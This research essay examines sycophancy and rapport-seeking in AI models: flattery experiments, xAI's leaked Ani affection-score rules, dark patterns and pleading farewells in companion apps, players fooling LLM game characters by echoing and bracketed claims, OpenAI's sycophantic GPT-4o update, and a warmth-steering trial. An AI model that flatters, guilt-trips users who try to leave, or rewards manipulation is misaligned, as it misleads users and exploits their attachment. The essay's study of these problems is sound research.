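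The third experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. People playing against the humanlike agent became less cooperative over time, while those playing against the robotic one did not. In the fourth, a simulation of a self-driving car, people did not consistently obey either kind of agent. Scott-Sharoni's explanation is that people tend to think machines are more objective than humans, which is called automation bias, and that an AI benefits less from this bias if it seems human.

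This is good evidence against assuming that a likable assistant can talk its users into anything. It has less bearing on flattery, because the experiments varied how human the agent seemed, not whether it agreed with the user. The trivia task also measured whether people would give up their own answer for the AI's, whereas accepting a sycophantic reply doesn't require them to give up anything. People who feel wronged are told that they were, and they can follow that advice without changing what they think or do. In the three-week study, users of the sycophantic version reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than the other groups, perhaps because much of it recommended what they already wanted to do.

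Rapport therefore doesn't always make an assistant more persuasive. A humanlike assistant may have difficulty changing a user's mind, but a sycophantic one can still make the user surer of a mistaken view. This is consistent with Cheng's results, in which a warm tone had no effect on people's judgments but agreement had a large effect.

### The flattery loop

Many researchers worry that flattery sustains itself. People like and trust an assistant that flatters them, so they use it more and rate it more highly. This gives its developer a reason to keep or increase the flattery. Cheng and colleagues call these incentives "perverse" because the feature that causes harm also attracts users. There is much better evidence that people like and trust flattering assistants than that developers respond by keeping or increasing the flattery.

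| Step in the loop | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery raises liking and trust | Measured | Fogg and Nass found more liking, and Cheng and colleagues found more trust |
| Flattery raises ratings | Measured in experiments | Cheng and colleagues found higher ratings of the replies in all three experiments |
| Flattery raises reuse | Partly measured | Cheng and colleagues measured intentions to return, and Ibrahim and colleagues measured a choice between chatbots |
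| Liking and trust cause the reuse | Mostly inferred | Experiments changed the flattery, not the liking or trust |
| Ratings and reuse reward more flattery | Inferred | Depends on how a company trains and selects its models |

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A preference after three short chats doesn't show that people would come back a month later. The twelve sessions of the long study don't show this either, because the researchers scheduled them and paid people for completing them.

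It is harder to establish whether trust or liking causes people to return. In Cheng's experiments, flattery raised both trust and the intention to return, but one may not have caused the other. People might return for the compliments even if they trusted the adviser no more than before. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that feeling understood accounts for 59% of the sycophantic version's effect on whom people would ask for advice, but this estimate comes from a statistical model, not from an experiment that varied how understood people felt.

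If users rate flattering replies highly, training a model on those ratings would make it flatter them more, as OpenAI thinks happened with ChatGPT in April 2025. None of the experiments in this section trained a model on its participants' ratings, so the link to training is an inference from how companies work.

The loop may also level off. Naveed and Fain tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the default version had no special instructions. The four did almost equally well on neutral knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up right 82% of the time, the default version 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

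Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written. In the policy discussions, people rated the accurate version lower than the default on respect (by 0.78 points out of 5), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52). They rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the default, which was already quite sycophantic, and did not talk to them for longer. In the email task, the final drafts did not differ significantly in quality between versions.

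Naveed and Fain caution that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its accuracy. A version that disagreed more gracefully might have closed some of the gap in ratings. A developer looking only at these ratings would see that making the model more sycophantic did not improve them, but making it less sycophantic clearly lowered them.

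## Chatbots that keep an affection score

Some commercial chatbots keep a score that the user can raise, which none of the chatbots in those experiments did. A language model writes the character's lines, and an affinity system like those in games tracks the relationship and unlocks rewards. Users can type anything, so designers cannot assign points to every possible remark in advance, and the program has to score each one as it arrives.

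### Ani's romance meter

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added animated characters to its assistant, Grok. The best known is Ani, a blonde 22-year-old drawn in the style of Japanese animation, who flirts with the user by voice or text. Euronews (2025) reported that xAI was also hiring an engineer for "waifus", a term for fictional characters who become romantic partners. Conger's *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, a New York Times report, describes how users progress through levels that unlock more sexual content, such as the option to dress Ani in lingerie.

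Much of what outsiders know about the scoring comes from leaks. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had exposed Ani's prompt, the instructions that xAI gives the model before a conversation starts. The scoring rules appear in cyoungberg's *Grok Companion Extracted Params*, an unofficial copy of the app's settings on the code-sharing site GitHub.

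Another leaked text, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, supports part of this file. It reproduces Ani's prompt in English and Chinese, with different instructions for her voice in each version. In cyoungberg's file, those instructions belong to two different score ranges, so the score apparently changed what xAI told the model. The point values have no such independent support.

According to the file, Ani's score runs from 0 to 100. The app sends the conversation to a language model with instructions to judge the user from Ani's point of view, and the model returns the number of points to add or subtract, which a scripted game would look up in a table. xAI wrote a separate set of instructions for each of the relationship's three stages.

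| What the user does | Neutral stage | Interested stage | Intimate stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greets Ani | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes ordinary conversation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is creative, kind and curious about her | +3 to +6 | +4 to +7 | +3 to +4 |
| Confides hardships or dreams | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Makes a light romantic comment | +5 to +10 | +6 to +12 | +2 to +4 |
| Makes a sexual compliment | No separate rule | No separate rule | +5 to +10 |
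| Is inappropriate for the stage | −5 to −10 | −8 to −14 | No separate rule |
| Is rude or, at the last stage, a "turn off" | −3 to −8 | −4 to −10 | −3 to −8 |

Flirting raises the score fastest. Suppose a user starts with 6 points, the bottom of the neutral range, and the judge applies the "interested" rules until the intimate range begins at 76. The user could reach 76 in 7 to 13 messages by making only light romantic comments, or in 20 to 50 by only confiding, but would never reach it through ordinary conversation alone. A user could therefore reach Ani's intimate range in an evening, while reaching ten hearts with Linus in *Stardew Valley* takes 57 days of greetings and gifts of yams.

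Ani also differs from games in awarding points for confiding. A player who gives Linus a yam loses nothing outside the game, but Ani's users earn points by sharing facts about their own lives. Someone who describes a hardship just to raise the score has still told a company about it.

### What the score changes

The score mainly affects Ani's voice and clothes and has little to do with whether she loves the user. The file assigns a tone of voice to each of five score ranges, from "a bit downhearted" at the bottom to a "sexy velvety voice" at the top. But at every score, from the first message, the main prompt makes her the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE" girlfriend in a codependent relationship. It also tells the model to be explicit and take the initiative most of the time. In *Dragon Age: Origins*, by contrast, Zevran confesses his deeper feelings only after the player has earned a lot of approval.

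The judge also works from a different description of Ani. At the neutral stage, its instructions describe her as having just met the user, still cautious and averse to advances that come too early. A new user could therefore lose points for reciprocating a sexual advance that Ani made.

Ani's jealous behavior also comes from the main prompt, in which xAI instructed the model to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to shout expletives when jealous. A married user named Carlos told Conger that when he asked Ani to stop being intimate with him, "she just went berserk on me," swearing and expressing jealousy. The product was probably working as xAI intended. Carlos later deleted his chat history, which effectively erased Ani's memory.

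Another user, Vivian, had a much better experience with Valentine, the male counterpart xAI introduced soon after Ani. She talked to him every day, sometimes for hours, and said she had become happier and started writing poetry again. Neither account shows what the score contributed, because Carlos and Vivian both described what a character said to them.

### Fan guides and the leaked rules

Guides to Ani repeat some rules from the file but also make claims that conflict with it. CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani*, published on the software company's blog, lists nearly the same point values as the file's neutral stage but gives the score's range as −10 to +15. The values are so similar that the guide may well be based on the same leak, in which case it isn't independent evidence for them. Conger, citing online guides, reports that users earn points for long conversations and for remembering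 earlier topics. The file has no rule for either, though a long conversation gives the user more chances to score.

The sources also disagree about when the lingerie unlocks. Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, a page by Grok enthusiasts, says level 5, but in the file a change of outfit unlocks at level 3 and requires 200 experience points. Since the score stops at 100, the levels must depend on some other total, and the file doesn't explain how users increase it. Tech Dev Notes also reports that romantic messages and praise raise Valentine's "romance meter" and that his level appears on the right side of the screen.

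The most reliable later evidence is Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), an assessment by a nonprofit that reviews media for families. Its testers used Grok from November 2025 to January 2026 and found that relationship levels still rose when users spent time with a companion or did things it "likes". They also found "streaks", which unlocked clothing for users who kept them going, and notifications that invited users back to sexual scenarios.

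There is little evidence about the meter after January. *Grok Companion Mode 2026 Update* (2026), an anonymous blog post, reports that the companions reached Android phones in March. The company, by then named SpaceXAI, released a new version of Grok in August, according to Hall's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026). The meter lasted at least six months and probably longer, but it is uncertain whether Ani still has it or whether the leaked point values still apply.

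### Five companion apps, screen by screen

Ani is one feature of a general assistant, whereas a companion app sells the relationship as its main product. To see how such apps treat a new user, Rauh and colleagues listed more than 130 of them. They then narrowed the list to apps that simulate a relationship with a customizable character and picked the five with the most users. These were Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

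One researcher followed a script to use each app and recorded the screen. In the first round, the researcher signed up and created a character. The second round covered everything available for free. In the third, the researcher bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and then went through the steps to cancel. The researcher also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what it did to bring the user back.

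Other team members then reviewed the recordings and marked each dark pattern and each humanlike claim, such as a suggestion that the character has feelings. Two people independently annotated the second and third rounds of each app, then compared notes. In the table, "information" covers missing, unclear or misleading statements, and "choices" covers options that the app hides or presents unequally.

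| App | Information | Choices | Other dark patterns | All dark patterns | Humanlike claims | Relationship levels and daily rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 | 51 | Yes |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 | 18 | Yes |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 | 19 | No |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 | 58 | Yes |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 | 25 | No |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 | 171 | |

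Many of the dark patterns would be familiar from any app that sells subscriptions. More than half of those involving choices presented the options unequally, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a small "X". Others depend on the user's relationship with the character. Paradot told the user that the character was forming memories, then displayed an offer to upgrade when the user clicked to see them.

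The apps differ little in their number of dark patterns, and Nomi has nearly as many as Paradot despite having no levels. However, annotators have more to mark in an app with more screens, so the counts can't rank the apps by how manipulative they are. Annotators also disagreed about 23 of the 276 cases. One dispute was over whether gating features behind the user's level is a dark pattern. BioWare gated scenes this way for years, and few people would call that manipulation, so the answer probably depends on what the user has to spend to reach the next level.

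### Levels and daily rewards

Linky, Paradot and Replika assign a level to the user's relationship with a character. Certain actions raise the level, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". Paradot measures the level in "relationship points", but the researchers found that it sometimes raised the level suddenly without explaining why.

The same three apps give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky puts this reward on the subscription screen, so anyone collecting it is likely to see the subscription offer daily. *Stardew Valley* also rewards a daily greeting, but the apps count real days, while the game's days pass only during play. A player who stops for a month comes back to the same friendships. Linky and Paradot also reward users for turning on notifications, and the apps without a daily reward still bring people back with messages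 or with characters who express worry about their absence.

Users can spend the currency on things for the character. Replika's shop, for example, sells clothes and furniture, and the character expresses pleasure when the user buys something for it. The character also appears in the background of subscription screens. BioWare earns nothing extra when a player gives Alistair a gift, but in Replika the character's gratitude helps sell the next item. Linky comes closer to gambling, with slot-machine games and random draws for cards of varying rarity.

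As with Ani, users don't have to earn the affection. Characters in all five apps commonly expressed vulnerability or longing from the start of the conversation. Of the 171 humanlike claims, 61 were about the character's inner states, such as emotions, and 46 were about its ability to act in the physical world, such as by going out for coffee with the user.

At least 67 of the claims were part of the interface rather than the model's replies. Replika, for example, has a diary of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. A company might blame an unpredictable model for an overly intimate reply, but not for a diary the company built into the app.

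Some users like this. Rauh and colleagues searched 13,984 Google Play reviews for mentions of the behavior they had observed, and found that humanlike features came up more often in favorable comments than in complaints. One Nomi user praised a companion who "feels like a real person in real time". Complaints were more often about technical failures that broke this illusion, such as characters forgetting what users had told them.

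### Telling the character goodbye

Near the end of the test, the researcher told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Linky's character asked, "Why would you do that?" Replika's asked why the user wanted to cancel their chats. Nomi's reply was the most emotional: "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." HiWaifu's character made the user feel slightly guilty but then walked away, and Paradot's sent only a picture of its own blank face.

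Nomi's founder, Alex Cardinell, told Conger that people can explore desire more safely with an AI companion than in person because "you can withdraw consent extremely safely by just closing the app". Nothing physically stops them from doing so, but Nomi's chatbot pleaded with a user who tried to leave, which makes leaving harder for anyone who has grown attached. Nomi has no relationship levels or daily rewards, so an app evidently doesn't need a score to pressure users this way.

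Each of these replies is a single message, and another attempt might have produced a different one, though studies of many more farewells have found similar behavior. The test shows what a new customer could encounter without looking for problems, but it was too short to show what happens at high relationship levels or after months of use. It also recorded only how the apps behaved in November 2025 with one kind of user, a man who had asked for female characters. Because that user was a researcher following a script, the results can't show how many real users come back for the daily reward or stay because a character asked them to.

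### Fooling the characters in *Where Winds Meet*

*Where Winds Meet*, a free online role-playing game by the Chinese developer Everstone Studio, attracted a large international audience in November 2025. It is set in medieval China, and language models write some characters' dialogue. According to PCGamesN, these characters may give the player a task, such as hiding some treasure. If the player satisfies them, they become friendly and occasionally send gifts.

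Players soon learned to satisfy the characters without doing the task. One method is to repeat the end of whatever a character says, as Solid Snake, the hero of the *Metal Gear* games, tends to do. If a character asks a player to find the buried treasure chest, the player answers, "The buried treasure chest?" and keeps repeating the character's words until it thanks them and ends the conversation. Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways To Screw* (2025) describes a player who finished a quest this way. Other players noticed that the characters put their own actions in brackets, so they used brackets to announce that they had already done what the character wanted.

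These accounts come from players' Reddit posts, so they show that the tricks worked for some people but not how often, and Everstone may have fixed them since. The bracket trick suggests that *Where Winds Meet* relied on the conversation to decide whether a character was satisfied, although the game must also keep track of what players own and have done. In a conversation, a sentence about handing over a chest looks the same whether or not the chest exists. In *Dragon Age: Origins*, the player can't merely claim to have given Alistair his mother's amulet, because the program checks that the player has it and records the gift.

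According to PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*, one player convinced a chatbot character called Zhao Dali that she was pregnant with his child, demanded child support and then told him the child had died. When another player asked him what to cook with potatoes and ketchup, he objected that tomatoes were unknown in China at the time. The model had learned enough history to reject the ketchup, but it had no record of events in the game that could contradict the pregnancy.

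The reason echoing worked is harder to explain. PCGamesN couldn't tell whether the characters were confused or exasperated. Echoing may also have worked because a player who repeats everything never contradicts the character, so the exchange gradually resembles a successful one.

A score that a language model awards from the conversation alone therefore measures how the conversation sounds. Everstone could solve this for quests by marking a task complete only when the game's records show it was done, and using the model just to word the thanks. This wouldn't work for affection, because no program's records show whether a user means a compliment. xAI instructs Ani's judge to reward romantic comments according to their "sincerity", but the judge can assess only the words. Someone who copies a heartfelt line from a guide may earn as many points as someone who means it.

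Scripted games can't detect sincerity either, since a player can defend magic just to please Morrigan. But that player has to know what Morrigan likes, whereas a general display of warmth is enough to fool Ani's judge. A language model judge like Ani's is harder to exploit through repetition, because it can detect when a user keeps doing the same thing. At the interested stage, Ani's judge subtracts 1 to 3 points for repetition, while Alistair would accept another dog bone no matter how many the player had already given him.

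### Rules, payment and endings

| | Scripted games such as *Stardew Valley* | Ani | Replika, Linky and Paradot | *Where Winds Meet* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can users learn the rules? | Yes, often exactly | Partly, from a leak and unreliable guides | Partly | By trial and error |
| How do they pay? | Usually once, for the game | Subscription for full access | Subscription and in-app currency | Free to play, with optional purchases |
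| Does the relationship end? | The story ends or the meter fills | No ending in the leaked settings | No ending seen in a short test | The task ends, but the friendship can continue |

The rules are harder to learn when a language model applies them. *Stardew Valley* players can look up exactly how many friendship points a yam earns with Linus. Even someone who has read Ani's leaked settings knows only that a romantic comment earns between 5 and 10 points at the neutral stage, and xAI would have to run the model to get the exact number. Gaider wanted some of this uncertainty in *Dragon Age*, but its players had already paid for the game. When users pay by the month, uncertainty about the next reward may keep them subscribed.

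Reports differ on whether Ani was free at first. Euronews said the companions were for premium users, while Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature* found them free on the iPhone. By January 2026, according to Common Sense Media, full access required a subscription. *Where Winds Meet* makes money more conventionally, from purchases that PCGamesN compares to *Fortnite*'s costumes. Its players can trick a character into friendship without anyone losing money, which may be why the press treated the tricks as a joke.

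Not all of these differences come from the language model. Many otome games with scripted characters also earn money from players' affection by selling random draws, and they can continue as long as the publisher adds new stories. But unlike Ani's developer, those publishers have to pay writers for every new scene. Even in the highest score range, where a player would normally have no further demands to meet, xAI's settings have Ani expect the user to be "deeper and more attentive".

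## How assistants learn to seek rapport without a visible score

Ani's affection comes from instructions that xAI wrote and could delete. An assistant such as ChatGPT can become warm or flattering without such instructions, because its developer trains it on people's reactions to its replies.

### From two replies to a habit

Preference training usually has four steps. The assistant writes two replies to the same message. A person or another model picks the better reply. After collecting many of these choices, the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant to produce more replies that the reward model scores highly.

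The reward model gives each reply a number r. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two of these numbers into the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 0.2 raises the chance to about 55%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Those choices don't include reasons, so a reply picked for its accuracy and one picked for a compliment in its first line both count as wins.

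Suppose someone asks for comments on a cover letter. Two replies give the same advice, but one opens with praise, and people choose that one 55% of the time. The reward model therefore scores it 0.2 higher. The last step of training favors the higher-scoring reply, which is always the one with praise. With nothing to restrain it, training would push the assistant toward praising every cover letter, whereas an assistant that matched people's preferences would open with praise only 55% of the time.

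Developers usually add a restraint, which is a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behavior. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training follows a simple rule:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(A)}{p_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(A)}{p_{\text{old}}(B)} \times e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

The table applies this rule to a model that was equally likely to write either opening before training.

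| How often people pick the reply with praise | Replies with praise after training, β = 0.1 | Replies with praise after training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

A 55% preference is about as weak as those Bhattacharjee and colleagues found for agreeable replies, but under these settings it produces praise in 88% or 98% of cases.

The effect is weaker when the replies differ in something people care about more. If people choose a correct reply over an incorrect one 80% of the time, correctness gives a reply a lead of 1.4, and a compliment that adds 0.2 can't make up for it. So a slight preference for warmth mostly matters when replies are otherwise about equally good. That is often the case when users ask about their plans or quarrels, because raters can't easily check which answer is right.

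A habit could arise through this arithmetic, but any particular assistant may have acquired its habits another way. Yang and colleagues found that models were, on average, about as sycophantic before preference training as after it. The best-documented case in which training on approval apparently made an assistant more sycophantic is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

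OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several weighted reward signals. The April update combined changes that staff had developed separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI writes in its longer account of the update that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also found that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

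A change in weights can reverse a model's behavior even if every signal stays the same. For example, if the primary signal takes 0.5 points off a flattering reply and users' thumbs-up clicks add 0.8, the reply loses 0.24 points overall when the primary signal has 80% of the weight. With equal weights, it gains 0.15, and training then makes flattery more common.

The new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, which compared the ratings and usage of a small number of users who received it with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy. The company released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

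The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to please users was therefore likely to do well on it. The testers' vague unease was better evidence because it didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first post about the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

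### What OpenAI has changed since

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even when users in an A/B test liked the model. It also promised to give hands-on testing more influence and said it might let volunteers try some updates early. In its first post, OpenAI had said that feedback would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not explain how it would measure this.

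Later changes dealt with emotional reliance as well as flattery. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduces benchmarks for emotional reliance and describes an update made that October with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that the update reduced replies falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. This figure doesn't show whether users came to rely on the model less. OpenAI's later safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026), includes a mental health benchmark and tests with simulated users who try to draw out bad replies.

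OpenAI also let users of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm, according to Analytics Insight's *GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 No Longer Available on ChatGPT* (2026). A user who turns up the warmth has at least chosen it deliberately, unlike one whose clicks, among millions of others, help train the next model.

The earlier, less sycophantic GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT after the rollback, and some people became very fond of it. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 but brought it back after users protested. It was removed from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model*. By then only 0.1% of users still chose it daily, according to Entrepreneur. That share of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April 2025 would be half a million people. One woman told the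 BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. OpenAI also faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned the model.

### Five levels of warmth

The people who mourned GPT-4o had chosen to keep using it, so their reactions can't show whether the model's warmth caused their attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning people to warmer or colder versions of the same model (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

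They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's replies in a chosen direction:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here h stands for the original activations, v for the steering vector and λ for the dose. Kirk and colleagues built v from about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Adding v makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes relationship-avoiding replies more likely. This is closely related to preference training, except that the researchers always chose the relationship-seeking reply as the preferred one.

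λ took the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 1, the model joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences, talked about itself and showed interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

Written instructions to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but participants could have persuaded the model to abandon the role. When simulated users asked for a different manner mid-conversation, models following written instructions moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25 points.

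The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the census by age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 talked to the model at least once and 1,820 completed the final session. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one session and answered more questions about a month later.

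The table compares the two warm levels with the two cold ones in the four-week trial. All ratings are on a scale from 0 to 100, and each figure is either an average over the trial or a measurement at its end.

| Rating | Warm models minus cold models |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
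| Relied on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 |
| AI assistants really are conscious | +4.9 |

People felt closer to the warm models but did not find them more useful. The cold models were colder than the ordinary version of Llama, so making an ordinary assistant friendlier would probably produce smaller differences.

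Friendliness may also not be the only cause, because steering the model toward relationships made it more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. Participants used a narrower range of levels, but their warm models probably still agreed with them more than the cold ones did. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of friendliness from that of agreement, which Cheng and colleagues were able to do for people's judgments of a conflict.

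### Liking fell while attachment grew

People found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold models more engaging over time.

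Attachment, by contrast, rose. Each week, people rated how sad they were that their conversations with the AI were over. These ratings rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Warm models also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, but a single session with one had no significant effect on this a month later.

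In close human relationships, excitement often fades while understanding deepens. Kirk and colleagues found that participants felt less connected and understood as the weeks passed, and that this decline was steeper with warmer models. But in a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic GPT-4o. Both results may be right, because the studies used different models, and the first varied friendliness while the second varied agreement. It is too early to say that a sense of being understood by an AI always fades.

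People found the model most engaging and became most attached to it at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5), and they liked it less at the highest level. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel at a robot that looks almost human. A developer who made an assistant as affectionate as possible would probably put users off, so competition for users may favor a moderate warmth that few of them would notice or complain about.

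The topic of conversation had a larger effect than the AI's warmth on how much people relied on it. Those who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew over the month. An assistant might therefore encourage reliance by inviting personal conversations, even if its tone is fairly neutral.

After four weeks, people who used warm models were no better off than those who used cold ones in emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04, not significant). Warm models put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

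Talking about personal matters did not help either. People who did ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people who had only one session, the politics group was a little better off and the personal group was about the same. This suggests that the personal group missed a small benefit rather than being harmed. The comparison is weaker than the others because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

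### An assistant that seems to remember

Half the participants in the four-week trial used a model with memory. After each conversation, GPT-4o summarized what the person had said and felt, and the researchers added the summaries to the model's instructions for later conversations. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, these participants rated it 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 among participants whose model had no memory.

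Memory did not make the model more likeable or engaging, though it did make the model seem slightly more like a friend (by 3.0 points).

Warmth could partly substitute for memory. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm model rated its apparent memory 13.2 points higher than those with a cold one. A game needs a stored flag before Alistair can bring up an old gift, but the warm version of Llama gave some of the same impression with no record. Kirk and colleagues suggest that relationship-seeking behavior creates an illusion of personalization. Perhaps a sympathetic remark fits so many people's lives that a user thinks the model knows something about theirs. Users who feel that an assistant knows them well may therefore be responding mostly to its manner.

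### One more person in 23

An average can hide large differences between people's reactions, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated each participant's trend. They counted people as liking the AI more if they rated it increasingly likeable and engaging over the month, and as wanting it more if their sadness at the end of each week rose.

| Trend over four weeks | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked it more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
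| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more but wanted it less | 13.8% |
| Liked it less but wanted it more | 23.0% |

Kirk and colleagues treat the last pattern as a sign of developing dependency, because people with an addiction may keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. The estimate is one more in every 11 when people who discuss personal matters with a warm model are compared with people who discuss politics with a cold one.

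The pattern is much milder than what people usually mean by dependency. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so it includes people whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly. "Wanting" was measured by a single statement about sadness, which rose mainly when the study was about to end. Because warm models started with higher ratings, those ratings had more room to fall. The estimate is useful for comparing warm and cold models, but it doesn't mean that one user in 23 becomes dependent.

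Kirk and colleagues also measured behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or say goodbye to the AI. Pay was fixed, so staying took extra time for no extra pay. In the four-week trial, 44% stayed, and the odds of staying were about twice as high as after a single session. Those who stayed had reported much more sadness than those who left (65.6 against 35.9).

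Some of these goodbyes may have been politeness. On average, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% at the other levels of warmth.

### Why first impressions mislead

Developers usually collect preferences after a single reply or conversation, when warmth is most appealing. In this trial, the warm models' lead in engagement was nearly three times as large in the first session as in the twentieth, so training on first-session engagement would reward an appeal that partly fades.

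Waiting a month before asking for ratings would reduce this error but might not change which model wins. The warm models were still 4 points ahead at the end, and as the cover letter example shows, training can turn even a small lead into a consistent habit. A company's usage figures might increasingly favor the warm models, because people's sadness at the end of each week grew as their enjoyment declined. This is an inference, since Kirk and colleagues scheduled the conversations and paid people to attend, but it shows why "long-term satisfaction" is an ambiguous goal. The warm models led on enjoyment and on people's wish for future companionship, but not on helpfulness or health.

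Assistants have become more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 messages to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 rate how relationship-seeking the replies were on a ten-point scale. Scores rose an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at λ = 0.28, more than halfway from Llama's ordinary behavior to the level people in the trial liked best.

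One would expect that trend if developers were training on short-term ratings, but there are other explanations. Some developers may have deliberately given their models more personality, and newer models may be better at sounding warm when a message calls for it. All the scores also came from one model, and its ratings of relationship-seeking may differ from those users would give.

### Attachment, addiction or neither

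A third of the trial's participants had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the year before it began, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT. Researchers disagree about what to call the bonds that can result.

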